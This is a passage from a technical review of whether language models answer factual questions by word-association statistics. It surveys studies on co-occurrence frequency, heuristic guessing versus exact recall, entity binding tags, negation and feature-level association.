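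A model that worked this way would need only a table of word pairs and the ability to add. The account also makes definite predictions:

- Frequency: a model should recall a fact better the more often its subject and answer occur together. Its wrong answers should be words that occur with the subject even more often.
- Word order: rearranging a prompt should change nothing. A name and a description should also cue each other equally well, because PMI is the same in both directions.
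- Roles: two prompts made of the same words should get the same answer, whoever did what to whom.
- Negation: "not" should add the same amounts to the scores whatever the rest of the sentence states.
- Unfamiliar names: a name that never occurred in training should contribute nothing, which leaves the rest of the prompt and any familiar parts of the name.

### Counting shared documents

The frequency prediction has the most support. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training data of several open models for documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% for questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% for those with about 10,000.

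Recall depends more on how many documents mention the subject and answer together than on how many mention either one alone. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number that mentioned only the subject or only the answer no longer correlated with accuracy. The researchers also checked whether questions about rare facts are harder in general. People did best on those questions, but they had the relevant text in front of them, so this compares human reading with the model's recall.

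In a second experiment, Kandpal and colleagues tested for a causal effect. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then trained it again after deleting every document that contained both the subject and the answer of a selected question. This removed about 30% of the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many such documents but changed little on questions with few, which both versions mostly got wrong.

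The deletions show that the documents matter, but not what the model learned from them, because they removed sentences that state the fact along with sentences that merely mention both names. The researchers labelled a sample of 300 documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A model that learned only from explicit statements would therefore also have done worse after the deletions.

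Later studies of OLMo, a family of models with public training data, found the same pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts recall across languages. The correlation appears early in training and then grows. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that frequency also correlates with how well a linear function captures a model's representation of a relation. The correlation was 0.82 for how often the relation's subjects and answers occurred together, 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects, and 0.59 for the frequency of the answers.

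Larger models still show the effect, though it may have changed. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that larger models improved mainly on popular entities. Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the BLOOM models that high accuracy on rare facts would take roughly a quadrillion parameters. That estimate now looks too pessimistic for facts on Wikipedia, since Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the rare facts in WikiProfile, although the two studies define "rare" differently. Even so, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes failures on infrequent knowledge as persistent.

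### Choosing the most frequent companion

A stricter test compares a language model with a baseline that uses only association. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, built such a baseline from the Pile, the training data of GPT-J. For each question, it picks from a list of possible answers the one that appears in the most documents with the subject. It got about 60% right, as did GPT-J when it had to choose from the same list.

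This result is striking because the baseline doesn't process the question. But the researchers gave it a list containing only answers to questions about the same relation, so for a question about a birthplace, every candidate was already a place. In effect, the counts were needed only to pick the candidate most associated with the subject.

The errors are more informative than the equal scores. When asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J answered "Google", which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, instead of "Nokia", which appears with it in 1,744. In 38% of its errors, GPT-J chose a word that occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. Co-occurrence counts don't explain the other 62%.

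The 38% is an average over very different facts. The share was 0% when the right answer appeared in every document that mentioned the subject, and 95% when it almost never appeared with the subject. Part of this increase is automatic, because no word can appear in more of those documents than an answer that is in all of them, and almost any word appears in more of them than an answer that is in almost none.

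Fine-tuning on the facts themselves raised accuracy, but facts that were rare in the Pile remained harder to learn. When Kang and Choi left the facts with the strongest word associations out of the fine-tuning data, GPT-J memorised more of the rare facts in that data but did no better on rare facts outside it.

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) compared three shortcuts that 32 BERT-type models might take: repeating a sentence seen in training, giving the answer that most often follows the phrase (such as "was born in"), or giving the answer that most often occurs with the subject. The researchers also wrote 194 "anti-patterns", phrases that call for the same kind of answer but change the relation, such as "is located next to the border with" in place of "is located in". A model that ignores the relation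 would answer both with the same country.

The table shows how much each shortcut raised the chance of the corresponding answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Most frequent answer for the subject | Most frequent answer for the phrase | Sentence seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| BERT-large | 19.8 | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 16.5 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.8 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

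In most of the models, the association with the subject had the largest effect. The researchers estimated the effects from existing models instead of retraining any on altered data, which works only if they accounted for everything that influences both the co-occurrence counts and the answers. That is doubtful, because the word that appears most often with a subject is often also the right answer, and a model that had stored the fact would give it too.

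The RoBERTa row is hard to explain by counts alone. Elazar and colleagues trained this model themselves on the same texts as BERT, so the word counts were identical. Yet the word that appeared most often with the subject had less than a third of the effect it had in BERT-base.

### Separating guesses from recall

A model can correctly complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" in at least two ways. It may have stored where Lindgren was born, or it may link Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, argue that earlier experiments mixed the two because they selected prompts only by whether the model answered correctly.

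Their method, PRISM, builds a separate set of prompts for each of four scenarios:

1. In generic language modelling, the prompt is the start of an ordinary Wikipedia sentence and doesn't call for a fact.
2. In guesswork, the model gives an answer of the right type but doesn't stick to it. The subject is real but obscure, and the answer is among the top three for only one wording of the question.
3. In heuristics recall, the model is consistent although it can't have stored the fact, because the researchers invented the subject. They kept only answers that a single surface cue could explain.
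4. In exact fact recall, the subject is real and well known, the answer is right and appears in the top three for at least five wordings, and the researchers' filters find no surface cue that would give it away.

The filters detect three kinds of cue. One is overlap between words in the prompt and the answer, as when GPT-2 XL gives "Hell" as the home of the invented Olre Hellspirit. Another is the sound of a name, as when it gives Japan as Hirashima Hideyoshi's country of citizenship. The third is the wording of the prompt apart from the name. GPT-2 XL gives Canada as Balo Windhair's country of citizenship, and "Canada" is also a likely answer when "he" or "she" replaces the name.

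Saynova and colleagues then repeated causal tracing and attention knockout on each set separately, using GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Causal tracing led to the same conclusions in all three models. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL. Its last two columns show the largest fall in the answer's probability when the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject or to the other words.

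| Scenario | Where restoring a vector or MLP output helped most | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Last token, late layers | 7% | 50% |
| Guesswork | Last token, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | No clear peak | Little or no fall | 20% |
| Exact fact recall | MLPs at the subject's last token, middle layers | 80% | 15% |

Only exact recall showed the clear peak that led Meng and colleagues to propose that middle MLPs supply facts at the end of a name. In exact recall, the answer also depended more on the subject and less on the other words than it did in the experiments by Geva and colleagues. When the model had no access to the subject, heuristic answers that came from the phrase became more likely, while those that came from a name became slightly less likely.

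The researchers also combined 330 cases of exact recall with 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The average again peaked at the end of the subject, although two-thirds of the cases don't show that peak on their own. An average can therefore suggest a single mechanism where there are several. This could affect the original results too. Meng and colleagues' study had classed 1,209 CounterFact prompts as known to GPT-2 XL. PRISM's filters found possible surface cues in 510 of them, and only about 478 looked like exact recall. However, the filters show only that a shortcut was available, not that the model used it.

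The heuristics prompts all contain invented names and the exact-recall prompts contain well-known ones, so some of the contrast between the scenarios may come from familiarity rather than the method of answering. In GPT-2 XL, the exact-recall set has 1,322 prompts but only 191 different facts. It probably also includes some guesses. One prompt is about the citizenship of Thomas Ong, who is from Singapore, where Ong is a common surname, so the model could have guessed the answer from his name. The last token also mattered more when the answer was improbable.

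PRISM shows that a link from a whole name behaves differently inside the model from a link that any Swedish-sounding name would activate. This doesn't refute the associative account, because a stored link from "Palermo" to "Sicily" is also an association.

### Names the model has not seen

The results for invented names in PRISM mostly support the prediction for unfamiliar names. With no stored fact to recall, GPT-2 XL relied on the phrase or on familiar parts of the name. It gave "philosophy" as the field of an invented Nina Schopenhauer and "anthropology" as that of Roch Chagnon, who shares a surname with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon.

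A chat model can also decline to answer. In the formula, the token with the highest total always wins, so something must raise the total for a refusal, and a name that never occurred in training can't do that. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers intervened on these features in a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model stopped declining and made up an answer about which sport he plays.

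The signal that a name is familiar applies to athletes and authors alike, and it doesn't favour any particular fact about them. It controls whether the model answers, but doesn't add support to a specific answer such as "basketball". If a name is familiar but the model hasn't stored the requested fact, the signal can wrongly suppress the refusal, and the model then guesses.

### Word order and roles

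The tests with shuffled definitions showed that the prediction that order makes no difference is false, though not wildly so. The reversal curse is a more serious problem for the account, because a description may not raise the probability of a name that appeared with it in every training sentence. A defender can respond by counting only how often B comes *after* A, which makes the links one-way.

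Simple association fails when the answer depends on which words in the prompt belong together. In an example from *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. The answer is Bangkok, but swapping the two countries changes it to Paris. Because the prompt still contains the same words, adding up each word's association with "Bangkok" gives the same score both times. Using one-way associations doesn't help, since both countries still come before the answer. Nothing in the training data can have linked this Bob to Thailand, so the model has to connect them while it processes the prompt, which researchers call binding.

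#### Tags that link a name to a country

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair a tag, or binding ID:

vector at "Alice" = Alice + name tag 1, vector at "France" = France + country tag 1

vector at "Bob" = Bob + name tag 2, vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + country tag 2

To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag is paired with his. The tags contain no information about Bob or Thailand, so the model can use the same tags for any two people.

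The researchers tested this in LLaMA-30B. They averaged the difference between the vectors of the second and first countries over many prompts, which cancels out the countries and leaves the difference between the tags. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags without changing the countries. They did the same for the names. The table shows the share of answers that still matched the original text, corrected for the model's general bias toward some answers.

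| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Exchanging one set of tags reversed the model's answers about who lived where, and exchanging both sets restored the original answers. When the researchers used random vectors instead, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or higher. The recovery in the last row is especially good evidence, since an edit that only damaged the vectors would have done more damage when applied twice.

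Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and tags from one task also worked in other tasks. For one question-answering task, however, they found that the model used a different mechanism.

#### Longer lists

The tags seem to become harder to tell apart when there are many pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups. They distinguish three kinds of information a model could use to find the answer.

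Suppose a text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second text into the first. The new answer depends on what the vector contains:

| Mechanism | Information in the copied vector | Answer in the first text |
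|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "the group with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | "the word pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem caused by the order of processing. After "Tim loves tea", a model may be asked who loves tea. The vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later, so the model needs a pointer to "Tim" that some earlier step has already found. An answer of "pie" could also mean that the copied vector contained the finished prediction, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a separate experiment that confirms the pointer.

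In Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms contributed more there. A simple model combining all three mechanisms predicted next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

These findings are consistent with an earlier test in which Feng and Steinhardt changed the encoded positions of the two names and the answers stayed almost the same. That test changed where the vectors appeared to be in the text after the model had assigned the tags, and a tag that means "second group" would survive such a change.

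The three signals partly add up and partly suppress one another in the logits, so the arithmetic resembles the associative formula. But the support has a different source, because "jam" gains it by belonging to the second group, whether or not it ever occurred near Joe's name in training.

### Negation

Early tests of negation favoured the associative account. BERT-large completed "Birds cannot" with "fly", and Elazar and colleagues give the example of a model that completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". Saynova and colleagues found eight prompts containing "not" among the CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL supposedly knew. The model completed one of them, "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", with "medicine", and the dataset counted this as correct.

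Fill-in-the-blank prompts are a poor test of how a model handles negation, because people usually deny things that someone might otherwise believe. A text that starts with "Sydney is not the capital of" is much more likely to continue with "Australia" than with "Peru", so a model can process "not" correctly and still predict a closely related word.

True-or-false questions are a better test, because negation reverses the right answer:

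| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is (not) in France | True | False |
| Paris is (not) in Germany | False | True |

Adding a term for the pair of places to a term for "not" can't produce all four answers, even if the account treats "Paris" and "France" as a single cue. Adding a term for the person to a term for the relation can't separate birthplaces from places of death for the same reason. A model that gets all four answers right, as current chat models ordinarily do with sentences this simple, must combine the negation with the claim in some way other than adding. Four short sentences are an easy test, and passing it is little evidence that a model can handle long texts with several negations.

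### Associations between features

An associationist can answer that the formula should have linked features instead of words. Inside the model, associations hold between features, and attention determines which features take part. Beckmann describes a similar process, called feature recall, in which an active feature scales a row of stored weights, and that row activates the features associated with the first one. Words are only the input and output of a chain of such steps.

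In this version, an answer's score is a sum of terms of the form

attention weight × strength of the feature × learned link from the feature to the answer

This account can cover all the difficult cases. In the question about Bob, attention selects "Thailand" because the tags match, and an ordinary stored link then leads from Thailand to Bangkok. A feature for "familiar name" has a negative link to "I can't answer". An MLP can combine "not" with a claim into a new feature, just as it can combine "Michael" with "Jordan", and the new feature can have its own link to "False".

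The reply abandons the original claim that cues work *only* because they occurred with the answer. The original account explained an answer by pairs of words that one can count in the training data, but the new one needs tags that match people to countries they never occurred with, and features that no list of words defines. Its terms also multiply attention weights by feature strengths, and the attention weights depend on other words, so the effect of one cue is no longer fixed.

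Learning which words occur together may not be enough for a model to reason with a fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, report that models store word co-occurrence in the middle layers, where it helps with simple questions but not much with reasoning. They find factual associations in lower layers, and models can use these in many kinds of reasoning. New facts generalised better when the training text implied them instead of stating them, and when the researchers made the model forget the co-occurrence statistics it had learned. An account based only on co-occurrence counts gives no reason to expect that forgetting them would help.

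The richer version also risks fitting any result, because every layer multiplies vectors by matrices, and one can read any matrix as a list of links. Beckmann points out that the same multiplication can be read as one input feature retrieving several stored ones, or as several input features combining to produce one output feature, as when a network detects a circle from its edges. Calling a step "association" therefore isn't yet a testable claim.

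He proposes a measure that might separate the two. For an output feature k with weights w₁ₖ to wₙₖ from the input features,

connectivity ratio = largest |wᵢₖ| / sum of all |wᵢₖ|

If the weights are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratio is 0.90, and one feature contributes most of the total weight, as in retrieval. If ten features have equal weights, the ratio is 0.10, which suggests combination. If the ratios across a whole model formed two separate clusters, that would support a real distinction, while a smooth spread would suggest that the difference is only a matter of description. Beckmann doesn't apply the measure to a trained model. Doing so would first require a reliable way to split the vectors into features, and the result could depend on the method chosen.

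Predictions about particular features are easier to test. Feng and Steinhardt could predict that swapping one set of tags would reverse the answers, that swapping both would restore them, and that random vectors would do neither. Any of these predictions could have failed. They came from a specific proposal about the tags and how the model matches them, whereas the general idea of association would also have been compatible with the opposite results.

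A test of association would need to use the training data. If features become linked by being active together, those that were active together more often in training should have stronger links. The correlation of 0.82 in the OLMo study is a first step, but it is based on counts of names in texts, not features in a model. Researchers would next need to record how often features are active together during training, then check whether those counts predict the links in the trained model.
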